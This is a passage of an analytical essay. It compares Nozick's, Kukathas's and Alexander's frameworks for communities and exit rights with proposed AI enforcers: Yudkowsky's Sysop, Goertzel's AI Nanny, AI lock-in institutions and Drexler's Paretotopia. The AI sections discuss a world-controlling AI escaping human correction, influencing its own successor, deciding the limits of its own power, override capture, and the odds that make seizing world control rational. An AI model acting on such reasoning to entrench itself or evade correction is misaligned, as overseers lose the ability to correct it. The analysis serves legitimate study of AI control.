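Nozick gives the framework a central authority, mainly to stop communities from invading one another or seizing one another's people and property. It would also settle disputes that communities could not settle peacefully and enforce each person's right to leave. It would interfere very little inside a community. Members could limit which books circulate, regulate sexual behaviour or insist on equal sharing, although he thinks a state may not impose any of these on its citizens. He allows communities such restrictions because people accept them by agreement, and because neighbours in a small community, unlike citizens of a large nation, cannot avoid seeing conduct that offends them.

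The founders of the valley were therefore within their rights. Nozick even opposes compulsory information programmes and waiting periods for adults who want to join a strange community. But Leah never chose to join the valley, and he accepts that children must somehow learn about the alternatives. He notes that a community may think it important to keep its young people from hearing of a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, and he lists this conflict among several he has not solved. His authority would protect Leah as she left the valley, but he does not say who would tell her that she could leave.

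He also leaves open how to select and control the authority, because he has nothing special to add to the usual writings on federations, decentralization, and checks and balances. That is reasonable in a book about an ordinary state, but a singleton would need more, because it would lack the outside checks that Bostrom listed.

### Kukathas and the sea between the islands

Kukathas makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains the metaphor in Kukathas's title, in which associations are islands and the liberal society is the sea around them, across which people move. The members of an association set its rules and enforce them on one another, and those who refuse to comply leave or face exclusion. Kukathas would give minority groups no special rights and would let them run themselves illiberally. Many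 recent liberals would instead give minorities special rights to protect their cultures but require them to respect the liberal rights of their own members.

He holds this view partly because he cares more about conscience than about choice. Most people did not choose their deepest convictions and don't want to review them, but they would suffer if they were forced to violate them. Norton points out that freedom of association is therefore valuable even to people who are not interested in freedom. A monk who has vowed obedience needs other monks and a monastery, but he may have no interest in other ways to live. On this view, an official who lectures the valley about its alternatives does not help its contented members and may force the elders to act against their consciences.

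Kukathas also gives the state no special standing to judge other groups, treating political society as one association among many. According to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), he clearly sympathizes with some forms of anarchism but does not rule out every role for the state. In an earlier article, *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he denied that the wider society has a right to require particular standards of education within cultural groups. Under his model, an authority would stop the elders from locking Leah in or dragging her back, but it would not send anyone to tell her that she could leave.

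This sounds heartless, but authorities with wider powers have done terrible harm. From the 1880s to the 1990s, Canada's government sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools, mostly under church management, to prepare them for life in the wider society. Teachers punished pupils for speaking their own languages, and thousands of children died. The officials believed they were rescuing children from backward communities. An authority as limited as the one Kukathas wants could not have acted on that belief, but it also could not help a child whose own community was making the mistake.

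### Alexander's united government

Alexander starts from a weakness in the rule that people may do anything that doesn't harm others. If the rule covers only violence and theft, it misses real but indirect harms, such as those from a tobacco billboard or an open box of doughnuts in a doctors' lounge. But if it covers indirect harms too, people can find a harm in whatever they dislike, and they never stop fighting over who may ban what. His solution is to let people who agree live together. In his story, a wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives, campaigners for social justice, free-market purists and people who want to lose weight sail off to found communities with their own charters.

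The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, which has these duties:

- It stops communities from attacking one another, using an army that they all pay for.
- It deals with harms that cross borders. If one island's carbon emissions threaten others, UniGov orders it to stop and can send the army.
- It protects communities from unwanted media. No one may broadcast to an island that has chosen to live without television.
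- It secures exit. Anyone can ask at a UniGov embassy for a free ticket out, and UniGov punishes any community that obstructs her or threatens her family.
- It enforces strict laws on child-rearing and teaches every child a class about the other communities and how to reach them.

UniGov also governs a capital that takes in anyone with nowhere else to go.

This is the only design in which someone has a duty to tell Leah about the world outside. The elders could still keep out books and broadcasts, so the class might be all she ever heard from beyond the mountains, which would give whoever wrote it unusual influence. Alexander wants the class to convey a basic view of the world free of brainwashing, and an official would have to decide what that view contains. In 1900, a conscientious official in London or Washington might well have included, as settled science, the claim that some races are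 inferior. Every child on every island would then have learned it, including those whose parents knew better.

### What leaving can and cannot correct

A person who leaves can skip most of the work of correcting an error. Once Leah knows that other places exist, she doesn't have to persuade the elders, organize a party or win a vote. People who stay may benefit too. Alexander argues that if workers could fly for free to an island with a worker-owned factory, the factory owners at home would have to treat the remaining workers better.

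But Alexander doubts that many people would move. Hardly any Americans move to Canada, although most people there speak their language and many Americans prefer its government's policies. They can move to another state by renting a van, but few do so for political reasons. Houses, jobs, friends and relatives keep them where they are. The people he cites who did leave, such as Jews in eastern Europe and Black Americans in the South, faced much worse treatment at home. Alexander concludes that his archipelago is not a practical solution, although he would like the world to become somewhat more like it.

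The second of these migrations shows how far exit can correct an injustice. Between 1910 and 1970, about six million Black Americans left the South, although some towns arrested labour recruiters and police pulled migrants off northbound trains. Those who reached Chicago or New York could vote, and their votes gave northern politicians a reason to support civil rights. Yet southern states kept segregation for half a century after the migration began, until mass protest in the South and federal laws that overrode the states ended it. A central authority limited to keeping the peace and protecting exit would have had no power to pass those laws.

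People who leave can also lose everything they have worked for. A colony of Hutterites, a Christian group that holds property in common, expelled two men, who then sued for a share of its assets. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused their claim, citing the group's religious autonomy. Nozick recognizes the problem for communities that change after someone has settled there. He suggests that people who join a community could write into their agreement a right to compensation if it departs from a stated structure, and could use the money to leave. This might help adults who can bargain before they join, but Leah was born in the valley and never signed an agreement.

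Someone who leaves a community may also owe it something, since it may have paid to teach her skills that she then uses elsewhere. Nozick leaves this question open. Alexander imagines higher taxes for people who leave an island after enjoying its expensive schools. They might pay the extra tax to UniGov, so that a lesbian who fled a conservative Christian island would not have to subsidize it, but leaving would still be more expensive.

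Even if leaving were free, people would use it to escape what they disliked, which is not always what is wrong. A community that exploited some of its inhabitants to keep the rest in comfort might attract many newcomers. Nozick's imagined worlds avoid this because every "rational" inhabitant can leave. By this he means beings with the properties that give humans their full rights, but he does not say what those properties are. If the founders of a real framework wrongly left some class of beings out of this category, those beings could not leave and the people who gained from exploiting them would have good reason to stay, so the filter would preserve the error.

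### Children who cannot choose

The most common objection to these designs concerns people like Leah. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* describes parents in isolated communities who grossly neglect their children's education. The children would know nothing of other ways of life and would be unprepared for life outside. UniGov's class deals with the first problem but does little about the second. If Leah can read and count only as well as life in the valley requires, a free flight to a modern city might leave her destitute.

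The US Supreme Court faced a milder version of the question in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed parents from the Amish, a Christian group that avoids much modern technology, to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas objected in a partial dissent that the court had weighed the parents' religious freedom against the state's interests without properly asking what the children wanted. In recent decades, more than four in five children of Amish parents have joined the church as adults. They may be happy with the life they know, or eight years of school may have left them with poor prospects elsewhere.

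Defenders of closed communities can rightly reply that every upbringing shapes a child's wishes. Parents who take their daughter to museums and send her to a secular school have also made choices for her, and she may grow up unable to feel at home in a life of prayer. But some upbringings are easier to revise than others. A girl who learns to read can still choose the valley when she is twenty, while one who never learns will find it much harder to choose the city.

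### Members who cannot safely leave

Adults can be trapped too. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin asked whether women in patriarchal groups have a realistic right of exit. Such groups often give girls less schooling, marry them young and raise them to believe a woman's place is in the home. The people with the strongest reasons to leave may therefore be the least able to. Exit also offers little to a woman who loves her religion and wants to change its treatment of women from within, because she would have to give up her community to gain her rights.

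The political philosopher Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), asked which of the losses people suffer when they leave a group the state may reduce. It cannot give an excommunicated Catholic the sacraments, since only the church can do that. It also should not force his former friends to keep inviting him to dinner, because they are free to choose their company. But if his employer sacks him for losing his faith, the state may step in. By this test, a liberal authority could help Leah find work and a home, but it could not make her parents write to her.

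Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience but argue that his theory doesn't protect it adequately, because it relies on exit while letting communities enforce their worldview on their own territory. A woman in the valley who has lost her faith but cannot leave her sick mother would have to pray in public every day against her conscience. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, accepts that the nature and scope of the right to leave depend partly on the group, the surrounding society, and the person's role and status. The more weight he gives to these factors, the harder it is to defend an authority that does nothing about them.

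A more forceful response would be to impose liberal rights inside every community. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* associates Okin with an interventionist position of this kind, which would let the state use even criminal law. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, Parekh warns that outsiders may misread the practices they want to reform. He describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves at school, partly to reassure their conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as subordination. Parekh calls it impractical, dangerous and counterproductive to deny groups their rights until they have reformed. A world enforcer that misjudged the headscarf would wrong Muslims everywhere, not just in one country as a national government would.

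Someone might reply that good enough exits would make intervention unnecessary. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) discusses a thought experiment in which the philosopher Michael Otsuka also imagines an archipelago. Otsuka suggests that if people had viable alternatives, respect for their choices would require others to accept even an oppressive society as legitimate. He is testing a principle, not defending any actual regime. Many readers will still think a husband wrongs his wife by dominating her, even if she could afford to leave tomorrow. Those who agree with Otsuka would have to decide how much schooling, money and safety make an alternative viable.

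### The cost of making exit real

Most of these problems have remedies, but the remedies give the authority more to do. To offer Leah a real choice, it would have to protect her from forced marriage, inspect the valley to check that her parents sent her to class, and make sure she learned to read. If she left, it would have to pay for her journey, give her a home and help her find work. To spare her the fate of the expelled Hutterites, it would also have to decide what share of the valley's property belonged to her.

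Alexander says that UniGov does very little apart from its work with children and taxes. Worldwide, the work with children alone would take more than two million teachers, if each of the roughly 1.3 billion children between the ages of five and fourteen attended one class a week and each teacher taught twenty classes of thirty. These teachers would go into every closed community on Earth, and they would have to report parents who kept their children away. UniGov would therefore have an official in every village, even if it left adults free to live by almost any creed.

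An authority built on Kukathas's model would need far fewer officials than one built on Alexander's and could make far fewer mistakes of its own, but it would leave many people in communities they would have fled if they had known how. Alexander's would free more of these people but would spread its own mistakes everywhere. Someone who wanted errors to be discovered might accept a good deal of local oppression to keep the central authority small, because people can at least compare one community with another.

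### Nobody can leave the framework

Once Leah knows about the other islands, she can leave the valley for any that will admit her. On each she will live under the same army, the same law on who may found a community, and the same list of beings with a right to leave. Nozick argued that people are unlikely to find the best society by thinking it out in advance, and that they should try many and abandon the bad ones. But they could not try many frameworks this way, because there would be only one, and its founders would have to design it in advance.

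Nozick saw part of this difficulty and asked whether people should be able to change the framework into one that suppresses some ways of life by force. He answered that it should be permanently voluntary, and thought this rigidity acceptable because it is very general and leaves room for so many kinds of life. In a 2001 book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he still held that a society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights (rights against interference).

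In a footnote, he suggests that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and adjust them as they see how the others work out. For example, one region could teach children about the alternatives at eight and another at fourteen, and people could compare the results after a generation. But he adds that all the regions would share some common framework. Under a singleton, nobody could judge that common part by looking abroad or escape it by emigrating. If the rules common to every island wronged Leah, moving to another island would not free her from them.

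## An AI that only keeps the peace: the Sysop and the AI Nanny

Nozick left open how to choose and control the authority that would guard his framework. Some writers on artificial intelligence have suggested building that authority as a machine, which would not take bribes or grow old. Its designers could in principle give it the protected rules and no goals of its own. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described one such enforcer around 2001, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described another ten years later.

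### A world with an operating system

"Sysop" is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer. Yudkowsky used the word for a superintelligence that would run the physical world much as an operating system runs a computer. Programs on an ordinary computer must go through the operating system to use the memory or the disk. It grants most requests but refuses any that would let one program overwrite another. In the Sysop Scenario, an AI would control the matter around people and handle their requests in the same way. People could have a castle or a new body if they wanted one, but the AI would block anything that violated another person without that person's consent, such as stabbing a neighbour.

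A singleton that only keeps the peace has very few rules, but their effect depends on how it interprets the words "person" and "consent". If someone created a conscious mind inside a private computer and tortured it, the AI would have to decide whether that mind was a person. It would also have to decide when a child is old enough to consent, and to what.

The AI would make forbidden acts impossible, whereas a legal system mostly punishes them afterwards. That would spare the victims, but it would also remove one way people challenge bad laws. In 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down the remaining state laws against gay sex in a case that began when police in Texas arrested two men for it. If the Sysop's rules included a mistaken prohibition, nobody could break it, so nobody could bring a test case.

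Yudkowsky offered the Sysop as a guess about what a benevolent superintelligence might do, not as a design for programmers to implement. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which he published in 2001, is largely about how an AI could acquire good goals and detect mistakes in them. The Alignment Forum's summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, describes a method for recovering even from an error in the basic design of an AI's goals. The AI would treat its goals as the product of a process that can go wrong. If a programmer typed "maximize" when she meant "minimize", the AI could trace the goal back to the slip and discount it. It is less clear what the AI should do about a mistaken conviction its programmers sincerely held.

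By 2004 Yudkowsky had turned to coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and would act where those wishes agreed. He thought programmers should not decide the moral content of the future, since their ethics might be as mistaken as those of earlier centuries. He also thought that arguing over what a friendly AI should do was a distraction while nobody knew how to build one. Coherent extrapolated volition would avoid fixing one moral theory in advance, but people would have to trust the AI's estimate of what they would want after more thought.

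### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, considers a machine that would hold back the "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. The machine could block this for good or delay it until people understood how to make it go well. He had set out the design in a magazine essay the year before. There, Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, reasons that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that it lets small groups do more and more damage, and that human regulators are too slow to keep watch. He also thinks that a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that was reliably good. His nanny would have:

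- intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes
- access to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, both online and in physical space
- control of a huge force of robots, and links to factories, vehicles and buildings
- strong inhibitions against changing its preset goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
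- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance
- a duty to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it may be misreading its goals.

Goertzel calls this intelligence mild, but people might understand the nanny's plans no better than apes understand the plans of the people who manage their forests. The nanny would also do far more than keep the peace. It would take part in medicine and farming, which Neyman's peacekeeping machine would leave alone, and it could veto inventions.

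The 200-year term is meant to make all this temporary, although Goertzel says he chose the number for convenience. If people still did not know how to proceed when it ran out, they could launch the nanny again. If they found the answer after twenty years, they would have to wait another 180, and he recommends patience. The term is also hard to reconcile with the ban on threatening technologies, because the more intelligent AI that takes over would be such a technology. Somebody would have to develop it with the nanny's permission, so the nanny would influence the choice of its own successor.

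The inhibition about majorities would stop the machine from doing things most people hate. But a liberal singleton's protected rules exist partly to shield people whom most others would like to stop. In 1968, a year after the US Supreme Court struck down the last state bans on interracial marriage, almost three-quarters of Americans told Gallup they disapproved of such marriages. An enforcer that deferred to a strong majority of Americans would have hesitated to protect those couples.

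Goertzel calls his own proposal odious and compares it to government, which he thinks people need because the alternative is rule by armed gangs. He wanted more people to analyse the idea and look for something better.

### How much of the alignment problem a nanny needs solved

A nanny AI would face the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its builders intend. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested in reply to Goertzel that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. The nanny has to understand what counts as a threat, a disease or an objection, and keep that understanding as it learns about a changing world. If it goes wrong, it will still control the world's robots.

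Goertzel finds it "wholly implausible" that a nanny would be harder to build than an AI that kept its good goals while repeatedly redesigning itself. He is probably right, since his nanny is barred from redesigning itself quickly. But Muehlhauser and Salamon need only the weaker claim that the two tasks share most of their difficulties. One of these is giving the AI the right goals at the start, and a ban on rapid self-improvement doesn't help with that.

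The difficulty of that first step depends on how the AI works. Goertzel expected advanced AI to have an explicit list of goals that designers could write. He conceded that turning an AI into a nanny might be harder if it closely copied the human brain and its designers barely understood how it worked. The leading systems of 2026 are closer to that harder case, because they are neural networks that learn from data, and their makers cannot read their goals off the code.

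Timing is a separate difficulty. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose work on the Singularity had prompted Goertzel's 2012 paper, replied in *The Singularity* that a nanny must be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence. By the time a nanny reached one level of intelligence, an ordinary AI would therefore have reached the next, making the nanny obsolete. An enormous joint project that far outspent every other might avoid this, but Chalmers doubts that the world could coordinate one. A single breakaway project could leave people worse off than if nobody had tried.

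In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution which already dominates the world would face an easier version of the alignment problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough for it. It could ban competing systems, so it could use slow, inefficient methods to check its own. Its AI wouldn't have to judge every borderline case as its makers would. For example, an AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction would be good enough if it stopped all flagrant violations and rarely disrupted normal life.

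These are good reasons to think the problem can eventually be solved. But the first two apply only after the institution has won, and Chalmers's point concerns the period before. The founders of an AI enforcer could work slowly and carefully once nobody could compete with them, but by then the enforcer would already be in power with their early mistakes built in.

### How an institution could keep one goal for a million years

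If the founders succeed anyway, how long could their institution keep pursuing the same goal? Finnveden and colleagues ask this about an institution staffed by AI. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

The founders would begin by recording what they want in more detail than a text allows. The people who wrote the Bible left no record of what they would have thought about later technologies, and nobody can ask them. A future institution could instead preserve whole minds, which might be uploads or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing borderline cases with the founders.

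Computers can store such minds almost perfectly, because each mind is a long string of digits and they can restore a damaged digit from other copies. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Machines can check their calculations in the same way by running each step several times. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion-step calculation needs about twice as much hardware per step as a million-step one.

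This method fails if one event damages every copy at once, as a meteorite would if they were all in one building. The institution would therefore spread its copies across the Earth and eventually into space. After that, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase them.

Even a perfectly stored mind can change as it learns, so for each hard case the institution could start a fresh copy, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for a ruling. To make sure the ruling didn't depend on how the case was presented, it could give several copies different summaries, with the arguments in different orders, and let them confer. The AI systems doing everyday work would try to do what these judges would recommend. Other systems would test those AI systems and frequently reset them to an earlier, trusted state. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that treating human minds this way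 would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI minds might matter morally too.

The institution would also avoid succession, which has ended many governments and which Caplan counted among the weaknesses of totalitarian rule. AI systems don't age, so no successor with other ideas would have to take over. This advantage may be small, though. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which indicates that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

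The other is revolt, which seems more important. Rebels often win because the government's own forces stop defending it. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within hours. Robots that shared the institution's goal would not change sides, and an unarmed population could do little against them without help from inside.

Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that such an institution is feasible. They are least sure about alignment and about whether every kind of drift is avoidable. They are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could give up growth and invention if these threatened its values. Setting aside the chance of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that stability for a trillion years is possible.

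### Good rules and mistaken ones

Finnveden and colleagues say an institution could preserve goals such as democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons or reverence for a particular religion. Error correction works equally well on all of them. It would protect a liberal constitution or a theocratic one, including any mistakes in it.

If the liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill had founded such an order, it might have stored a copy of his mind and asked it, a thousand years later, whether the right to liberty covers everyone. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others, but he thought despotism legitimate for those he called barbarians if it aimed at their improvement. He had also spent 35 years working for the company that governed much of India.

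A fresh copy of Mill might read the history of India under British rule and drop the exception. The institution would then have to decide whether he had learned something or his values had drifted. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests testing for drift by giving a less informed copy of a mind a fair summary of what the better informed copy now believes. If the less informed copy is confident that the other has abandoned a rule it never wanted broken, the institution has grounds for suspicion. The Mill of 1859 might well react that way. An institution that feared drift could reject the better judgement and keep the argument away from later copies. It could keep even incoherent values stable by preventing progress in philosophy.

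The founders could instead build an enforcer that resists every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to work this way, and add that some stability of this kind may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. Such an enforcer would guard elections, a free press and an amendment procedure for as long as it lasted, and the inhabitants could revise nearly everything else. It would still need fixed definitions of who may vote and what counts as a fair debate. If those definitions kept Mill's exception, the people it excluded could not vote on removing it.

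### What counts as harm

Even an enforcer with good rules has to interpret them. Suppose a protected rule forbids parents to harm their children, and a deaf couple refuses a cochlear implant for their daughter, born deaf. The implant is an electronic device that gives many deaf children useful hearing, and it works best when implanted in the first few years of life. By the time the girl could choose for herself, she would have lost much of the benefit.

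If harm means leaving a child without an ability that she could easily have had, the parents are harming her. They might reply that harm means making her life go worse, and that her life will go well because she will grow up fluent in a sign language, with friends and a community that do not regard deafness as a defect. The enforcer cannot choose between these meanings of "harm" by measuring hearing or by asking doctors how well implants work.

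Experts have got a closely related question badly wrong. In 1880 an international congress of teachers of the deaf, meeting in Milan, voted to prefer speech to sign language in schools. Only one of its 164 delegates was deaf. Many schools then banned signing for most of a century, and large numbers of deaf children left with a poor education. In 2010 a later congress in the same series formally rejected the resolutions. Constitutional courts also misread words, but their judges retire and are replaced. If an enforcer had stored the minds of the Milan delegates as its authority on harm to children, fresh copies would have gone on ruling against sign language, unless the institution allowed them to learn from the deaf adults who suffered under the ban.

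The enforcer's reading of the rule would affect who was left to dispute it. If it required implants everywhere, then after a few generations few children would grow up signing, and the community best placed to object would have shrunk. If it let parents refuse, some children would grow up to wish their parents had chosen otherwise, and by then an implant would work less well. If it left the decision to each community, it would still be ruling that refusing an implant is not the kind of harm the rule forbids.

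A smarter machine would not necessarily avoid the problem. Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* argues that it is logically incoherent to imagine an AI with friendly instructions doing something monstrous, such as putting everyone on a drug to make them happy. He expects that a system built that way would detect the fault itself. Even if he is right about such wild misreadings, decent and well-informed people hold each view in the implant case, so the machine could adopt either and have no fault to detect.

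### Who may overrule the enforcer

The enforcer might decide that refusing an implant is harm, and deaf people all over the world might object. Goertzel's nanny would have to be open-minded towards thoughtful critics, but it would judge for itself who was thoughtful and whether they were right. Goertzel concedes that it could misinterpret this duty too, and then cling to its misreading of its other duties. He says only "Oops" about the possibility that someone discovers a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

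The 200-year limit would not help much, because eight generations of deaf children would live under the ruling, and the nanny would then hand power to a more intelligent AI rather than back to the people who objected.

The obvious remedy is to let humans overrule the machine, but then somebody could capture that power. One critic asked Goertzel whether the developers might secretly make the nanny obey only them. He replied that they would have good reason not to, since rivals who suspected it might torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would lower the risk. Openness is a much better safeguard than the fear of torture, because if a secret password did exist, torture might transfer control of the world to the torturers.

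Capture would also be more dangerous than it is in a human state. A general who seizes a capital still depends on thousands of people who may refuse his orders, as Ceaușescu's soldiers did in 1989. Machines that obey whoever lawfully holds the override would not refuse, so the obedience that prevents mutiny would also protect a usurper.

Founders could divide the override among several people. Suppose nine guardians hold keys and any five can change the enforcer's instructions. A faction would have to win over five guardians to capture the enforcer, and five holdouts could block a needed correction. If the founders require eight keys, a faction needs eight guardians, but only two holdouts could block a correction. Each additional key required means that a faction must win over one more guardian and that one fewer holdout is needed to block a correction.

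A narrower override would be less tempting to capture. The guardians might be able to suspend the enforcer's interventions but not give it orders. They could then stop it from imposing implants but couldn't send its robots against their critics. A faction that captured this power would gain no army, although it might be able to raise one by suspending the ban on private armies. The founders could prevent that by exempting a few rules from suspension, such as the bans on war and weapons of mass destruction. But the guardians and the enforcer would sometimes disagree about whether an exempt rule covered an intervention, and if the enforcer settled those disputes, it would be deciding the limits of its own power.

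## Drexler's plan for an agreement that leaves every party better off

An enforcer that settles the limits of its own power is dangerous even if its rules are good. The American engineer Eric Drexler, who became known in the 1980s for his ideas about building machines atom by atom, hopes to secure peace without such an enforcer. In a 2018 talk in London, he used the name "Paretotopia" for futures in which all parties gain so much that nearly everyone would strongly prefer them to the present. The word combines "utopia" with the surname of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

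Many parties would reach such a future by agreement and keep their different governments, religions and aims afterwards. Drexler describes the result as many compatible policies rather than a single pattern for the whole world.

### Why a thousandfold gain changes the bargain

If two parties divide a fixed total, one can gain only what the other loses. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that advanced AI could weaken this conflict by greatly expanding the total, perhaps a thousandfold. He measures the value of resources by their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same, and going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as large a gain as going from $100 million to $200 million.

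Drexler makes the argument with diagrams, but a short calculation shows how strong it is. Suppose A and B start with half a unit each, and the total then grows from 1 to G. A can accept an equal split, which multiplies its holdings by G and is worth ln G. Or it can try to seize 90%, which would multiply its holdings by 1.8G and be worth ln(1.8G). If the attempt fails, A is left with its original half unit, a gain of 0. Trying to seize 90% is better when A's chance of success is greater than ln G ÷ ln(1.8G).

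If resources grow by half, the threshold is 0.405 ÷ 0.993, or about 41%. If they grow a thousandfold, it is 6.91 ÷ 7.50, or about 92%. In both cases a successful seizure is worth only 0.59 more than an equal split, but A loses far more by failing when there are more resources to share. The second column of the table gives these thresholds, and the third gives the thresholds for a party that values every additional unit equally.

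| Growth in total resources | Threshold if value follows the logarithm | Threshold if every unit counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 41% | 29% |
| 10-fold | 80% | 53% |
| 1,000-fold | 92% | 56% |

In the third column, the threshold never rises above five-ninths, however large the gain. A government that only wanted to house and feed its citizens would soon run out of uses for more resources. But some utilitarians want the universe to contain as many happy people as possible, and they would not run out, because twice the resources could support twice as many people. These utilitarians, or an agent that valued expansion for its own sake, might accept a 60% chance of taking over the world when a merely greedy ruler would refuse it.

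War could also leave the loser worse off than before. If a failed attempt left A with a tenth of its original holdings, the thresholds under logarithmic value would be 82% for growth by half and 94% for thousandfold growth. Fear of war is the main deterrent for A when the gains are modest, but enormous gains give A a strong reason to share even if it would lose only its part of them by failing.

Drexler acknowledges that his argument works only if the leaders face, in effect, a single decision about a large expansion. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If the doublings came one at a time and A could try to seize 90% at each, the threshold each time would be only 54%. World output has typically grown by about 3.5% a year, and a thousandfold increase would take two centuries at that rate. The argument therefore depends on growth being very fast and leaders expecting it.

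Drexler's past forecasts are a reason for caution about the timing. In the discussion of the essay *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one commenter cited an evaluation of thirty-year forecasts that seven futurists made in 1995. Drexler came last. He had expected that by 2026 people would have machines that build things atom by atom, minds uploaded into computers and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. Another commenter replied that he had almost entirely stopped predicting dates and now wrote about what is possible. That reply is enough to defend his arithmetic, but governments will change their plans only if they expect the abundance.

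### Defences that threaten nobody

Wealth would not end arms races by itself, because a rich neighbour can still attack. States often face a security dilemma, in which one arms to defend itself, its neighbour mistakes this for preparation to attack, and both end up less safe. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage over attack and observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) suggests that AI could bring about both conditions by helping states to design defensive weapons that are no use for attack, and to check that their rivals are building only such weapons.

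Drexler calls the result defensive stability, and he expects it to come from scale more than from any special weapon. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he objects that people who ask whether a technology favours defence usually assume that attackers and defenders build in similar quantities. Suppose an interceptor costs three times as much as the missile it destroys. If two states spent equally on attack and defence, the missiles would outnumber the interceptors. But if both had stopped building missiles and could confirm it, automated factories might produce enough interceptors to stop every remaining missile.

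A defensive system threatens other states if only one side has it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, partly because a state with good enough defences could strike first without fearing retaliation. Drexler therefore wants states to deploy their defences in coordination and verify each step, so that none gets far enough ahead to exploit its lead.

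The order in which the technologies arrive makes this harder. Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, expects provably secure software to come first, then verification tools, huge manufacturing capacity and rapid deployment of new systems. Overwhelming defences would come last, because they depend on all the others. States might therefore spend years with AI that had improved their weapons but could not yet protect them. Drexler warns that a nuclear power that believed it was losing the race might strike before its rival could win.

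### Verification that reveals only what is needed

States often refuse inspections because an inspector who counts their weapons may also learn how the weapons work or where to hit them. Drexler's answer is structured transparency, which means controlling who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the secret ballot and the sniffer dog as familiar examples. Voters learn the totals but not how their neighbours voted, and a dog can show that a suitcase contains no bomb without revealing what else is in it.

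Most inspections reveal more than this. A doorman who checks a customer's driving licence to see whether she is old enough to drink also sees her name and address. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. A related problem is that nobody can take a secret back once someone else has copied it. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can greatly reduce these problems, and they mention that researchers who study how to verify nuclear warheads have begun to borrow from it.

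Suppose inspectors need to know whether a sealed container holds a genuine warhead, and its owners will not reveal the design. Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts, which in this case would work as follows:

- Input privacy: a machine analyses measurements of the warhead without showing them to the inspectors.
- Output privacy: the machine gives only a yes or a no, from which nobody can work out the design.
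- Input verification: the inspectors can confirm that the measurements came from this container and not from a recording.
- Output verification: both sides can confirm that the machine ran the agreed test.
- Flow governance: neither side can change the test without the other.

In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler applies similar ideas to monitoring people. Software could remove names from records, reject improper questions and limit how many questions officials may ask. An agency that could open only 1,000 personal files a year in a country of fifty million would need 50,000 years to read them all. That limit is a real restraint compared with universal surveillance, but it protects the public better than it protects dissidents, because a thousand files might cover every opposition leader, newspaper editor and senior judge. Dissidents would also need a rule about whose files officials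 may open and why, and somebody outside the agency to approve each request.

Somebody also has to watch whoever runs the system, and Trask and colleagues accept that adding an overseer creates another party who could misuse what it learns. Their paper deals with how to enforce a chosen flow of information and leaves open which flows are right. If two governments agreed that inspectors need to see missile factories but not prisons, the technology would enforce that choice effectively, whether or not it was the right one.

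### Agreements drafted before anyone wants them

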